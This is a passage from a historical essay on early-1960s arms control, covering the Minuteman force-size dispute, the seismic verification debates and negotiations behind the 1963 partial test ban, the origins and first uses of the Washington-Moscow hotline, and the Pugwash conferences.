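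The recruits had less success in the dispute over the number of Minuteman missiles, and there were recruits on both sides. The Air Force wanted 2,300 in silos and 300 on railway cars by mid-1967. McNamara proposed 900 and 100. He rejected a force able to disarm the Soviet Union because it was almost certainly impossible, would cost too much, and might provoke an arms race. He also rejected a force that could only destroy cities, because he wanted to be able to hit Soviet bases and missile sites if deterrence failed.

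McNamara claimed that the services' larger forces, which cost about $10 billion more over five years, would destroy few additional targets. That was true of cities, since in his tables for 1967 both forces destroy the same share of Soviet urban industry, whatever the assumptions. It was much less true of military targets under his pessimistic assumptions, where the smaller force destroys 43 per cent of unprotected Soviet ICBM sites and the larger one 97 per cent. An officer who cared most about destroying Soviet weapons could reasonably read the same tables as a case for more missiles. McNamara had a better argument about missiles in hardened silos, because even the larger force would destroy only a quarter of them in the middle case.

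The White House reviewers agreed that the Air Force's figure was too high, but most thought McNamara's was too high as well. They pointed out that his analysis could also justify a smaller force. They asked why the country needed 41 Polaris submarines to threaten 200 Soviet cities when the 29 already on order could threaten about 150, and whether a larger force might lead Moscow to build more. McNamara inadvertently strengthened their case in his memorandum, which put the number of operational Soviet ICBM launchers at 25 to 50 and said that if the Soviet Union sped up, Washington would find out in time to expand its own production.

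Kaysen returned to the subject in October 1963, in comments that the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. McNamara now planned 1,200 Minutemen. Kaysen thought that with small changes of emphasis the same argument would support 950. Under expected conditions the larger force would kill 71 per cent of the Soviet population instead of 68. The case for it rested on a set of six unfavourable assumptions all coming true together, and even if each was as likely as not, the chance of that was 1 in 64. He also compared the reasons McNamara had given each year:

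| Year of proposal | Main justification | American missiles planned | Estimated Soviet targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Striking Soviet forces in a controlled way after an attack | 1,987 | 1,775 |
| 1962 | Limiting damage to the United States if deterrence failed | 2,163 | 1,510 |
| 1963 | "Assured destruction", the certain ability to destroy much of Soviet society after an attack | 1,972 | 1,540 |

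The justification for the number of missiles changed every year, but the number hardly did. Kaysen suspected it was the lowest McNamara thought the services would accept, and he predicted that Enthoven would respond to him by changing the argument and keeping the number. Kaysen did not press the point because a cut would save only $50 million in the next budget and he did not want to give a political issue to supporters of Barry Goldwater, the conservative senator preparing to run for president.

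The Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that reviewed spending, pressed for a smaller force. McNamara refused its proposal on 27 November, five days after Kennedy's assassination, according to *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy, November 30, 1963*, and the dispute went to Johnson. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* argued that McNamara's own analysis made the need for more than 950 questionable.

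The Minuteman force eventually stopped at 1,000 missiles, within 50 of the 1963 critics' figure and well under half of what the Air Force had requested in 1961. But the deeper cut that the White House reviewers had thought safe in 1961 never happened, and the Navy got all 41 submarines.

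## The nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1963

The dispute over Minuteman missiles stayed inside one government, but on nuclear testing American scientists also had to persuade Soviet experts, who had the same measurements and wanted a different answer. The negotiations lasted five years, and for most of that time they depended on whether seismologists, who study waves that travel through the earth, could tell a small nuclear explosion deep underground in another country from an earthquake.

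### Fallout

People first wanted a ban because of fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after an explosion in the air. In 1954 an American test called Bravo, equal to 15 million tons of TNT, contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Debris from a Soviet test fell on Japan later that year. As Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the chemist Linus Pauling predicted many more cancer deaths if testing in the atmosphere went on, and Teller replied that cigarettes shortened lives far more than fallout did. (A CTBT is a comprehensive test ban treaty, one that covers every environment.)

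Eisenhower had his own arms control ideas and was not drawn to a test ban. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) concludes that protest at home and abroad convinced his administration that any arms talks would have to put testing first. He also finds that protesters had little influence on the details once negotiations began.

Fallout also changed how the laboratories tested. In 1956 American crews waited as long as three weeks for winds that would carry the debris to an acceptable area. On 19 September 1957 the United States detonated the 1.7-kiloton Rainier shot in Nevada, the first test to keep all its radioactive products underground. A ban would now have to cover explosions that left no debris in the air to collect.

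### Explosions and earthquakes

In the 1950s seismologists relied on the P-wave, the fastest of the seismic waves, to tell explosions from earthquakes. It moves through the earth's interior much as sound moves through air. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground should rise first at every station. In an earthquake, masses of rock slip past each other, pushing toward some stations and pulling away from others, so the ground should drop first at some of them.

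The test works only where this first motion stands out from the constant trembling of the ground. A distant station may detect a small event without showing which way the ground first moved. A network can therefore detect many events that it cannot identify, and about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as Rainier's.

Early in 1958 Killian asked a panel under Bethe whether the United States could monitor a test ban. Rainier was the only underground nuclear explosion the panel could study. The panel concluded in April that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect explosions down to one or two kilotons. Teller objected that it had ignored deliberate evasion. Richards and Zavales criticize the panel for also judging whether the remaining risk was acceptable, a political question, when it had no diplomats or political scientists.

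### The Conference of Experts

Eisenhower wanted technical talks before political ones. Khrushchev at first refused, saying experts could not settle a political matter, but later agreed. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. James Fisk of PSAC led the Americans, who formed one team with British, French and Canadian scientists. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, and Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent their own. Dulles told reporters the Americans would need no political guidance. The State Department sent three junior observers, while Moscow sent Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat.

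The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and the oceans, using sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. The size of the monitoring network depended on what was needed to detect underground tests. Western scientists estimated that existing seismic stations could identify only 5 per cent of events the size of a one-kiloton explosion, but 90 per cent of those the size of a 20-kiloton explosion. They also refused to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion, because a technician could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires.

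Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events at one kiloton would take about 650 posts, if five stations had to record a clear first motion each time. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships, which the conference adopted in substance. Each land post would have about ten seismometers and about 30 specialists. This network would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. Between 20 and 100 such events a year would remain unidentified, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

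Herbert Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for the CIA, says the Soviet side made concessions at the conference, accepting 15 to 20 monitoring posts on its territory, occasional sampling flights with foreign observers aboard, and the principle of inspection. Many of the Americans had arrived expecting Moscow to use a ban as cover for secret tests. Scoville says every Western representative he asked had changed his mind, partly because the Soviet scientists had pressed for a network sensitive enough to catch one-kiloton explosions. Teller thought the conference had been a mistake, because a country hiding tests would have the advantage over those trying to detect them, as a bootlegger has over the police.

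The experts did not settle who would order inspections. The West wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, and the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case, with each member having a veto. Eisenhower nevertheless offered to open negotiations on 31 October and to stop testing for a year. All three nuclear powers rushed through large test series in the weeks before that date.

### New data and the big hole

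The American series, Hardtack II, included several underground shots, which undid the agreement reached in Geneva. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told Tsarapkin that the network could reliably identify only events of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than five. The Rainier signal now looked weaker than seismologists had thought, and they needed a first motion at least three times as large as the background noise, rather than two. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion.

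Soviet negotiators refused for months to discuss the new data. When seismologists from both sides finally met in November 1959, they disagreed about nearly everything. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how much depended on two formulas relating an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, to its seismic magnitude *M*, a logarithmic measure of the size of its waves:

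- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The two formulas give similar magnitudes for a 20-kiloton explosion, 4.95 and 5.07. For one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2, and many more earthquakes exceed 3.65 than 4.2. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now said 25,000, while the Soviet scientists said 7,400 and later 3,000.

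The Soviet seismologists reached their formula by leaving out the smaller explosions and discarding readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away. The earth's structure weakens the waves at those distances, which was a reason to treat the readings with care, but the American statistician John Tukey accused the Soviets of distorting the numbers. The Soviets also argued that the American seismographs did not match the 1958 specifications. Barth found that every scientist's position followed his nationality, although the Americans disagreed about whether a ban was desirable. He found no sign that either side was arguing in bad faith.

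Albert Latter, a RAND physicist, had meanwhile worked out how to hide an underground test. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the surrounding rock and pushes it permanently outward, which sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb goes off in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays so low that the rock springs back. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300.

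Bethe, who wanted a ban, presented the theory to the Soviet delegation alongside Latter, who opposed one. Bethe recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned". Fedorov asked why Latter, who had written a book with Teller against a test ban, was there at all. The Soviet experts eventually conceded that the theory was sound but said nobody had shown that it worked in practice.

In 1960, an experiment called Cowboy used chemical explosions in a salt dome to test whether firing a shot in a large cavity reduces its seismic waves. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* describes the design, which compared eight shots in two spherical cavities with nine in packed holes. The experiment confirmed that cavities reduce the waves, but estimates of the reduction differed. RAND's *Concealment of Underground Explosions* kept a factor of 300 as the best estimate for a cavity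 in salt compared with a packed shot in Nevada rock, and concluded that a 20-kiloton test could escape detection by the Geneva network. Richards and Zavales took the same results to suggest a lower factor.

Digging a large enough hole would also have been difficult. Latter, Martinelli and colleagues (1960), in *The effect of plasticity on decoupling of underground explosions*, put the volume needed for full muffling at 70 cubic metres per ton of yield. A 20-kiloton bomb would need a cavity of 1.4 million cubic metres, or a sphere about 140 metres across. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for a shot of only 100 tons, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to dig, though unlike a cheating government they did not have to keep the work secret.

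### The Berkner panel and Project Vela

Killian responded to the new data by appointing a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner, with Bethe, Latter, Romney and Tukey among its members. In March 1959 the panel reported that much of the lost monitoring capability could be recovered. Increasing the seismometers at each post from 10 to 100 would make first motions easier to see. Adding unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones would make it possible to identify 98 per cent of events at one kiloton.

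*Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* concluded cautiously that exploding a bomb in an underground cavity could muffle its seismic signal "by a factor of ten or more". The signals from two Nevada shots of about the same yield had already differed by that much without any attempt at muffling. The attached analysis gave a more alarming factor of about 700 at long distances, which in theory would let a 3.5-megaton explosion pass for a five-kiloton one. The panel asked for experiments because nobody knew how real, cracked rock would behave.

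Seismology could not yet supply the answers. Only a few dozen institutions practised it, and they kept their records on paper that outsiders rarely saw. National funding for basic seismology in the United States came to about $0.7 million a year. The panel recommended about $18 million a year, plus $12 million in each of two years for test explosions, and the government spent what the panel had recommended for seismology. ARPA ran the programme as Project Vela. It paid for a network of about 125 stations, most of them abroad, with identical instruments. It also paid for arrays of linked seismometers and for instruments in deep boreholes, which picked up signals five to ten times more clearly. The network's earthquake records also helped geologists establish that the earth's crust consists of moving plates.

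Only some of Vela's findings supported a ban. In December 1961 the three-kiloton Gnome shot in New Mexico produced stronger waves than a five-kiloton test in Nevada, and stations in Japan and Sweden recorded it. But seismologists who used the waves to locate the shot placed it outside the area that inspectors could have searched under a Soviet proposal. They also estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, which would have led them to classify it as an earthquake. The true depth was about 350 metres. A test in loose, dry soil produced a signal only a seventh as strong as one in the volcanic rock where the Americans usually tested.

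The most useful result for the negotiators was a lower estimate of the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Seismologists had extrapolated the old estimate from the records of 1932 and 1936. With better data, they cut it from 100 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 a year to about 40. Only 10 to 15 of these would remain unidentified, so the United States could now ask for fewer inspections.

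### The number of inspections

In February 1960 the American delegation proposed banning underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which it estimated to be equivalent to about 20 kilotons, with an annual quota of inspections. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold a month later but wanted an unpoliced pause in smaller tests and did not specify a quota. The informal pause in testing ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began its largest series yet, which it had clearly been preparing for some time. After that, American officials would not accept another pause without inspection. In 1962 they dropped the threshold, and their draft treaty again covered every test.

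The figures below, for inspections each year on Soviet territory, come mostly from Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*.

| Date | American figure | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | About 20 | None named |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than 12 | 0 |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |
| June 1963 | 7 | 0 |

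The Soviet offer of three inspections at the end of 1962 followed the Cuban missile crisis and may have rested on a misunderstanding. In October Wiesner told Fedorov privately that if Moscow accepted a few inspections, he was confident Washington would lower its number, though he did not mean as few as three. Moscow also claimed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had mentioned two to four. Dean denied this, but American delegates never denied the Soviet account of Wiesner's conversation. Khrushchev said later that he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to offer three because he believed this would settle the matter. When Kennedy replied that the Americans wanted eight to ten, Khrushchev felt betrayed and thought he could not ask his colleagues for more. The informal talk between scientists failed because it committed nobody, which was also why officials on both sides had considered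 it useful.

The technical case for any exact quota, whether three inspections a year or seven, was thin. William Foster argued that a government would have to save one or two inspections until the end of the year to deter late cheating, so a quota of three would leave very few to use before then. Dean estimated that 50 to 75 events a year in the Soviet Union would remain unidentified once the threshold was gone. At 60 events, seven inspections chosen at random would cover about one in nine, and three would cover one in twenty. Officials replied that they would use intelligence to decide where to look. The scientists working on inspection said only that a visit had some chance of finding proof. They could not estimate that chance and had never held a field exercise. McNamara was reportedly willing to accept six inspections and Wiesner thought five was enough, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff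 considered seven too few.

The two governments also disagreed about how inspections would work. Khrushchev regarded inspection as an opening for spies, and his negotiators would not discuss procedures until the West accepted their number of inspections. The Americans would not fix a number until they knew the rules. They had offered to let Soviet crews fly the inspectors in, and Khrushchev wanted screens over the aircraft windows. Kennedy also needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In May 1963 the staff of Senator Joseph Clark counted at most 57 votes for the American draft with seven inspections, ten short. Wiesner later wondered whether the Senate would have accepted a full ban with any number of inspections. A compromise at five might therefore have produced a treaty that the United States never ratified.

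### The Moscow treaty

A ban that left out underground tests avoided the dispute over inspections, because each country could detect the other kinds of test largely from outside the other's territory. Eisenhower proposed a version in 1959, but Khrushchev rejected it. In July 1962 Brazil revived the idea at the disarmament conference in Geneva, arguing that tests in the air and in space were the most dangerous and the most disturbing to the public. People then feared that radioactive iodine from recent tests was contaminating milk. On 27 August the United States and Britain proposed two drafts, a full ban with inspections and a partial ban with no control system. Moscow rejected both, the partial ban because it permitted underground tests.

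According to Jacobson and Stein, the two governments were by then learning less from each new explosion in the atmosphere, so they had less to lose by stopping. In May 1963 Senator Thomas Dodd, a critic of the full ban, introduced a resolution for a partial one, with 33 co-sponsors. In a speech on 10 June, Kennedy still asked for a full ban and announced talks in Moscow. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a partial ban, for the first time without also demanding a pause in underground testing.

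Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, led the American team, which included Carl Kaysen and John McNaughton. Lord Hailsham, the science minister, led the British, and Gromyko negotiated for the Soviet Union. Talks began on 15 July. The Americans had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, in case a full ban was still possible, but their hosts told them that every Soviet seismologist was out of town or busy. Within days the delegations were working from the Western partial draft of the previous August, and on 25 July they initialled the treaty, which had no verification provisions. The clause on debris crossing borders, taken from the Western draft, was partly meant to stop governments from covering a bomb with earth and calling the test underground.

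Kennedy needed the Joint Chiefs' support to win over the Senate, and they asked for four safeguards in return: a large programme of underground tests, well-supported weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the safeguards seriously harmed the cause of disarmament.

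### Testing after 1963

Over the next three decades the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. That was a slower pace than in 1962, when the United States alone conducted more than ninety tests. France and China refused to sign the treaty and went on testing in the air, China until 1980. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, the concern that had brought the public into the debate, but it did little to slow the design of new weapons because underground testing continued.

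The continued testing gave seismologists the data they had lacked in 1958. They found that first motion was a poor way to tell explosions from earthquakes, because noise often hides the ground's initial movement. Comparing the P-wave with the slower waves that travel along the earth's surface worked better. Earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions do, typically by a factor of five to ten in a 1963 study of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions. Seismologists could rule out most other suspicious events because they occurred too deep for drilling or far out at sea.

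Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s, seismic methods were as good as the United States had wanted in 1963. Romney had testified that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions, but the number turned out to be about zero. American officials in 1960 had equated magnitude 4.75 with 20 kilotons, but it corresponded to only about 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site, where the rock carries seismic waves more efficiently. The threshold that both sides nearly agreed on in 1960 would therefore have restricted Soviet testing far more tightly than the Americans realised. Even with better seismology, the Joint Chiefs would still have worried about muffled and very small tests, and Khrushchev would still have feared spies. Apart from a short attempt in the late 1970s, negotiators did not return to a full ban until 1994.

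## The Washington–Moscow hotline

On 20 June 1963, five weeks before the test ban negotiators initialled their treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to connect their capitals by a direct line. Semyon Tsarapkin, who had argued with the Americans for years about seismographs, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) for Moscow, and Charles Stelle signed it for Washington. The agreement did not limit weapons or require inspectors. Both governments had proposed such a line months before the Cuban missile crisis, and some Americans had been promoting one for more than four years. Popular accounts, such as Maranzani's *In Case of Emergency* (2013), usually say that the hotline came out of the crisis.

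### Who thought of it

*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) credits two people with first suggesting to American officials, in 1958, that they set up a direct link to Moscow. One was Schelling, who was then studying how false alarms could start a war that neither side wanted. The other was Jess Gorkin, the editor of the Sunday newspaper magazine *Parade*. Atkinson writes in *Epicenter* that Schelling saw the need for the link while consulting the people in charge of American nuclear forces, which turned up several oversights that seemed obvious once noticed. Atkinson relies on an interview Schelling gave nearly fifty years later.

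Schelling's suggestion went to Henry Owen of the State Department's policy planning staff, who passed it to Gerard Smith, the staff's director. Gorkin campaigned publicly through open letters in *Parade*. In 1960 he raised the idea in person with Khrushchev and with Kennedy, then a presidential candidate, and both expressed interest.

PNND, a network of legislators who support nuclear disarmament, puts the origin earlier, saying that drafts of a hotline had existed since 1954, but does not say who wrote them. According to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, the Soviet Union made its first specific proposals against surprise attack in 1954, so PNND may have confused those proposals with hotline drafts. In 1960 Schelling also praised *Red Alert*, a paperback thriller about an American bomber general who tries to start a war, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*.

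Schelling thought the idea was ancient. In a passage of *Arms and Influence* (1966) quoted in Isegoria's *Don’t speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026), he wrote that no modern writer had explained the problem better than Xenophon. A Persian army was escorting a Greek army out of Persia, and each suspected the other. The Greek commander asked for a meeting because he knew of frightened men who had struck first at people who meant them no harm. The Persians used the meeting to kill the Greek leaders. Schelling concluded that the Greeks had been wrong to think that only trust could make distrust less dangerous.

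It is probably impossible to establish who first thought of the hotline, since the idea could occur to anyone who wondered what a leader would do about an ambiguous radar signal. Schelling and Gorkin brought it to people who could act on it.

### Objections inside the government

By April 1961 American intelligence analysts were studying the proposal, which was then for a telephone link. The CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961) argues that the link would be most useful if a single missile or bomber escaped control and headed for the other country. That country's leader would probably believe the explanation, because nobody would plan an attack that began with one weapon and a warning. The CIA draft of the paper adds that if American radar picked up signs of an attack, it would be useless to ask Khrushchev whether one was under way. The president should instead tell him what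 the Americans suspected and that their bombers were taking off as a precaution. Khrushchev might then recall an attack, or at least understand why the bombers were in the air.

The analysts also had serious doubts. A leader might be out of reach, and he would often be unable to explain at once what his forces were doing. He could then offer only general assurances of peace, which a leader planning a surprise attack would also offer. Governments often keep their intentions vague on purpose in a crisis, and a direct line would let one side demand answers that the other did not want to give. Khrushchev might call every time an American reconnaissance plane flew near the Soviet Union. The analysts expected Chinese leaders to be suspicious of the link, and thought Konrad Adenauer of West Germany and Charles de Gaulle of France would dislike it because Washington and Moscow might use it to settle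 matters that belonged to NATO.

Secretary of State Dean Rusk advised Kennedy to propose a telephone line when he met Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, but the subject did not come up. The Berlin crisis revived the State Department's interest in July, and Khrushchev privately said he was still interested. On 18 April 1962 the United States formally proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government, but it did so in an outline of a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which neither government was likely to sign soon.

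The Soviet Union put a similar clause into its own draft disarmament treaty. FAS dates the amendment to 16 July 1962, while Simon and Simon date it to June. Moscow would agree to a communications line only as part of a treaty abolishing armies. The CIA draft had predicted in 1961 that Khrushchev might use the idea as leverage in disarmament talks.

Kennedy was not pressing for a hotline either. On 23 July a reporter asked whether he planned a direct telephone line to Khrushchev for emergencies. *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev*, from Realtime1960s' digest of the period's news, reports that he said he had made no such plan and that the problem was a difference of viewpoint, not communications.

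### October 1962

Three months later, communications were part of the difficulty during the Cuban missile crisis. The two leaders exchanged letters through embassies, which had to encode, transmit, decode and translate them. Time reported in 1963 that some exchanges had taken as long as seven hours, and Maranzani writes that the Americans needed more than twelve hours to receive and translate one of Khrushchev's messages. *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) describes how Khrushchev had a reply read out on Radio Moscow on 27 October because a broadcast would reach Kennedy sooner than a diplomatic cable. That day Kennedy's advisers were also trying to reconcile two contradictory letters from Khrushchev.

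On 12 December the United States submitted a working paper to the disarmament conference in Geneva with several measures to reduce the risk of war, including the communications link. This time the Americans said that the two governments could adopt the measures separately. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963. On 10 June Kennedy said in a speech that a direct line would help each side avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings" in a crisis, which was nearly the opposite of what he had told the reporter. The line went into operation on 30 August, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis.

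### How much the crisis explains

People often draw the lesson that a good idea should be ready when a crisis comes. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known version in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In his account, problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately, and specialists may work on a proposal for years before anyone in power wants it. A "policy window" opens when a crisis, an election or some other event makes officials look for an answer. Advocates can then attach their proposal to the problem, but they must act quickly because the window soon closes.

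The hotline fits Kingdon's account fairly well. Its promoters had a proposal from 1958, and in October 1962 a president who had denied having a communications problem found that he had one. It fits less well in other respects. Kingdon was writing about American domestic policy, where a window has to open in only one government, but the hotline also needed Moscow's agreement. Moscow changed its position more than Washington did, giving up its condition that the line come with disarmament. The Berlin crisis of 1961 had also drawn attention to the idea, but it led only to a clause in a treaty that nobody signed.

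The crisis also exposed a somewhat different problem from the one the proposal was meant to solve. Schelling and the CIA analysts had been thinking mainly of accidents and false alarms, but in October 1962 the leaders were bargaining over a deliberate Soviet deployment and needed to exchange offers faster. The same line happened to serve both purposes.

Other proposals from the same months were just as ready, and the crisis did not rescue them. FAS lists the measures that each government put forward:

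| Measure | American proposals, 1961–62 | Soviet amendments, July 1962 | Agreed in 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct communications between leaders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advance notice of large military movements | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exchange of military missions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Observation posts at transport centres and air bases | Yes | No | No |
| International commission on the risks of war | Yes | No | No |
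| Ban on joint manoeuvres by two or more countries | No | Yes | No |

Advance notice of troop movements and military missions are the most useful comparisons with the hotline, because both governments had proposed them in writing. They probably failed in part because each would have revealed something about a country's forces to the other side, which was also Khrushchev's objection to test ban inspections. The hotline revealed nothing about either side's forces and cost little. It also addressed the slow communication that both leaders had experienced in October 1962, whereas slow notice of troop movements had not been a problem then. The two countries returned to advance notice in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other of certain missile launches and to use the hotline to do so.

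The delays would probably have led to some improvement even if nobody had thought of a hotline. Both governments had seen how slow their embassies were, and by the late 1960s their ordinary diplomatic channels were at least as fast as the hotline. But speeding up the embassies would have taken years, and messages would still have passed through two foreign ministries. The earlier work gave officials a proposal that both governments had already endorsed in principle, so they only had to separate it from the disarmament package and settle the technical details.

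### What the two governments installed

The hotline carried written messages and was never a red telephone. Planners had dropped the idea of a telephone because leaders talking directly might lose their tempers, phrase something badly or be mistranslated. A written message gave each side time to think. Time magazine reported that Kennedy feared a few heated words over a telephone might lead to war.

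The main circuit was a leased cable that carried teletype messages from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried service messages and served as a backup, according to Det danske Fredsakademi, the Danish Peace Academy. Each government had to keep its own end working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The Americans sent four teleprinters to Moscow, and the Soviets sent their own machines to Washington, according to Realtime1960s' *Moscow-Washington Hot Line Up and Running*. Schelling later wrote that some people hailed the line as an innovation, while others were astonished that leaders did not already have one when anyone could telephone his mother across a continent. He added that such links "may not exist unless somebody has thought to provide them".

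Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, points out that Schelling and other strategists also expected leaders to need to communicate during a war, to agree on limits and above all to stop it. The hotline's teletype cable was not built for that. Miller cites a 1983 warning by Harvard researchers that anything beyond a very small nuclear war could disable the line.

### The war of June 1967

Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, and the United States was Israel's main supporter. Neither side had used the line during the three weeks of mounting tension before the war. Israel attacked on 5 June, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first message at 3.45 that afternoon, Moscow time. He and President Johnson exchanged nineteen messages in six days, and Kosygin began every exchange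 but one.

Simon and Simon suspect that Moscow had drafted the first message before the war. The message was vague and lacked urgency, and it mentioned only the fighting between Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Kosygin had also inspected the equipment beforehand and remarked that he might need it soon. This evidence is only suggestive, because Soviet leaders may not have known how far the war had spread, as Simon and Simon concede.

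The next day, little of the delay in diplomacy came from the cable. The Soviet leaders settled their position overnight but did not send it for about ten hours. Johnson's reply arrived five hours after that, when the American and Soviet ambassadors at the United Nations were already negotiating. When the ambassadors agreed on a ceasefire resolution, Kosygin used the hotline to tell Johnson, who already knew.

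Johnson's reply did lead the Soviet press to drop its accusation that American aircraft had joined the attack on Egypt. He told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are", and the Soviet government checked with its own ships in the Mediterranean. Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats went on denying the charge.

The exchange closest to Schelling's original purpose came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin about the attack, so that Moscow would not misread the movements of American forces going to the ship's aid. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson that he had done so.

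On 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced in Syria, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten action, "including military", unless the fighting stopped within hours. Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast but made no threat in reply. The Americans told Kosygin that Israel had accepted the ceasefire and did not intend to take Damascus. The two sides exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, and by the end Kosygin was helping the Americans reach the Syrian government, with which Washington no longer had diplomatic relations. Meanwhile, a Soviet intelligence officer had arranged to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would respond to intervention. The lunch took place too late to matter, and if the hotline exchange had gone badly, the Soviet leaders would have acted without the official's answer.

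Johnson told Kosygin two weeks later that the line had helped them ease the situation. It did help over the *Liberty* and, in the end, on 10 June, although the fighting also stopped because Israel had by then taken the Golan Heights. Simon and Simon argue that the hotline's main value is symbolic, because using it invites the other leader to act, for a few hours, as if the two trusted each other. This would help explain why leaders kept using it after ordinary channels had become as fast, but it does not fit every case. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recalled sending a message over the hotline during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure".

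## Pugwash and the Soviet experts

Soviet leaders could accept the hotline without accepting any American theory about nuclear war. To accept limits on missile defence, they would have to believe that a country that had lost more than twenty million people in the Second World War would be safer without a missile defence, because a defence encourages the enemy to build more missiles and, in a crisis, gives an advantage to whoever fires first. American strategists and scientists had argued about such claims in public for years, but the Soviet Union had no independent strategists for them to argue with. Its General Staff worked out nuclear strategy in secret, and until the mid-1950s Soviet scholars had largely avoided international relations as a subject. The Americans who wanted to limit missile defence therefore took their case to Soviet physicists.

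### The Pugwash conferences

In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others issued a manifesto calling for an end to the nuclear arms race. It led to the first Pugwash conference, in July 1957, which had 22 participants from ten countries, nearly all of them scientists. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, paid for the conference. According to Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study of unofficial diplomacy, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity at the time to discuss nuclear policy with each other.

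Eaton was openly friendly toward the Soviet Union, which made him an awkward patron. In September 1960 a news agency, citing Eaton, reported that "his" scientists' conference would meet next in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Sachse, in *Patronage Impossible*, calls that report the last straw.

Pugwash participants came as individuals, met in private and could try out ideas without committing anyone. The Soviet delegates had less freedom. Their government decided who could attend, kept them under surveillance and hoped to use the conferences to spread its foreign policy. According to the historian Fabian Lüscher, on whom Rani draws, a scientist who contradicted Moscow too loudly could lose his place, but one who only repeated the official line could not work with his Western colleagues. State control had loosened somewhat by the mid-1960s, but the Soviet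 group still had to defend its funding. Its head, Mikhail Millionshchikov, did so in a report to the Academy of Sciences, cited in a review by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security.

*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) introduces studies of Pugwash groups in six other countries, from Austria to Japan. Those groups widened the conferences' membership beyond the two superpowers, but only Soviet and American scientists could hope to influence the governments that would have to sign a missile treaty.

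Pugwash made large claims about its influence early on. In 1962 Gromyko proposed at the United Nations that the two superpowers keep a small number of missiles, a "nuclear umbrella", until a late stage of disarmament. Pugwash (1964) wrote in its newsletter that there was "little doubt" its discussions had inspired him, and named two speakers. The British politician Philip Noel-Baker spoke in 1963, after Gromyko had made the proposal, but the physicist Patrick Blackett spoke in 1962 and could have influenced him. Soviet participants were less impressed with Pugwash's record. In 1967 the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal.

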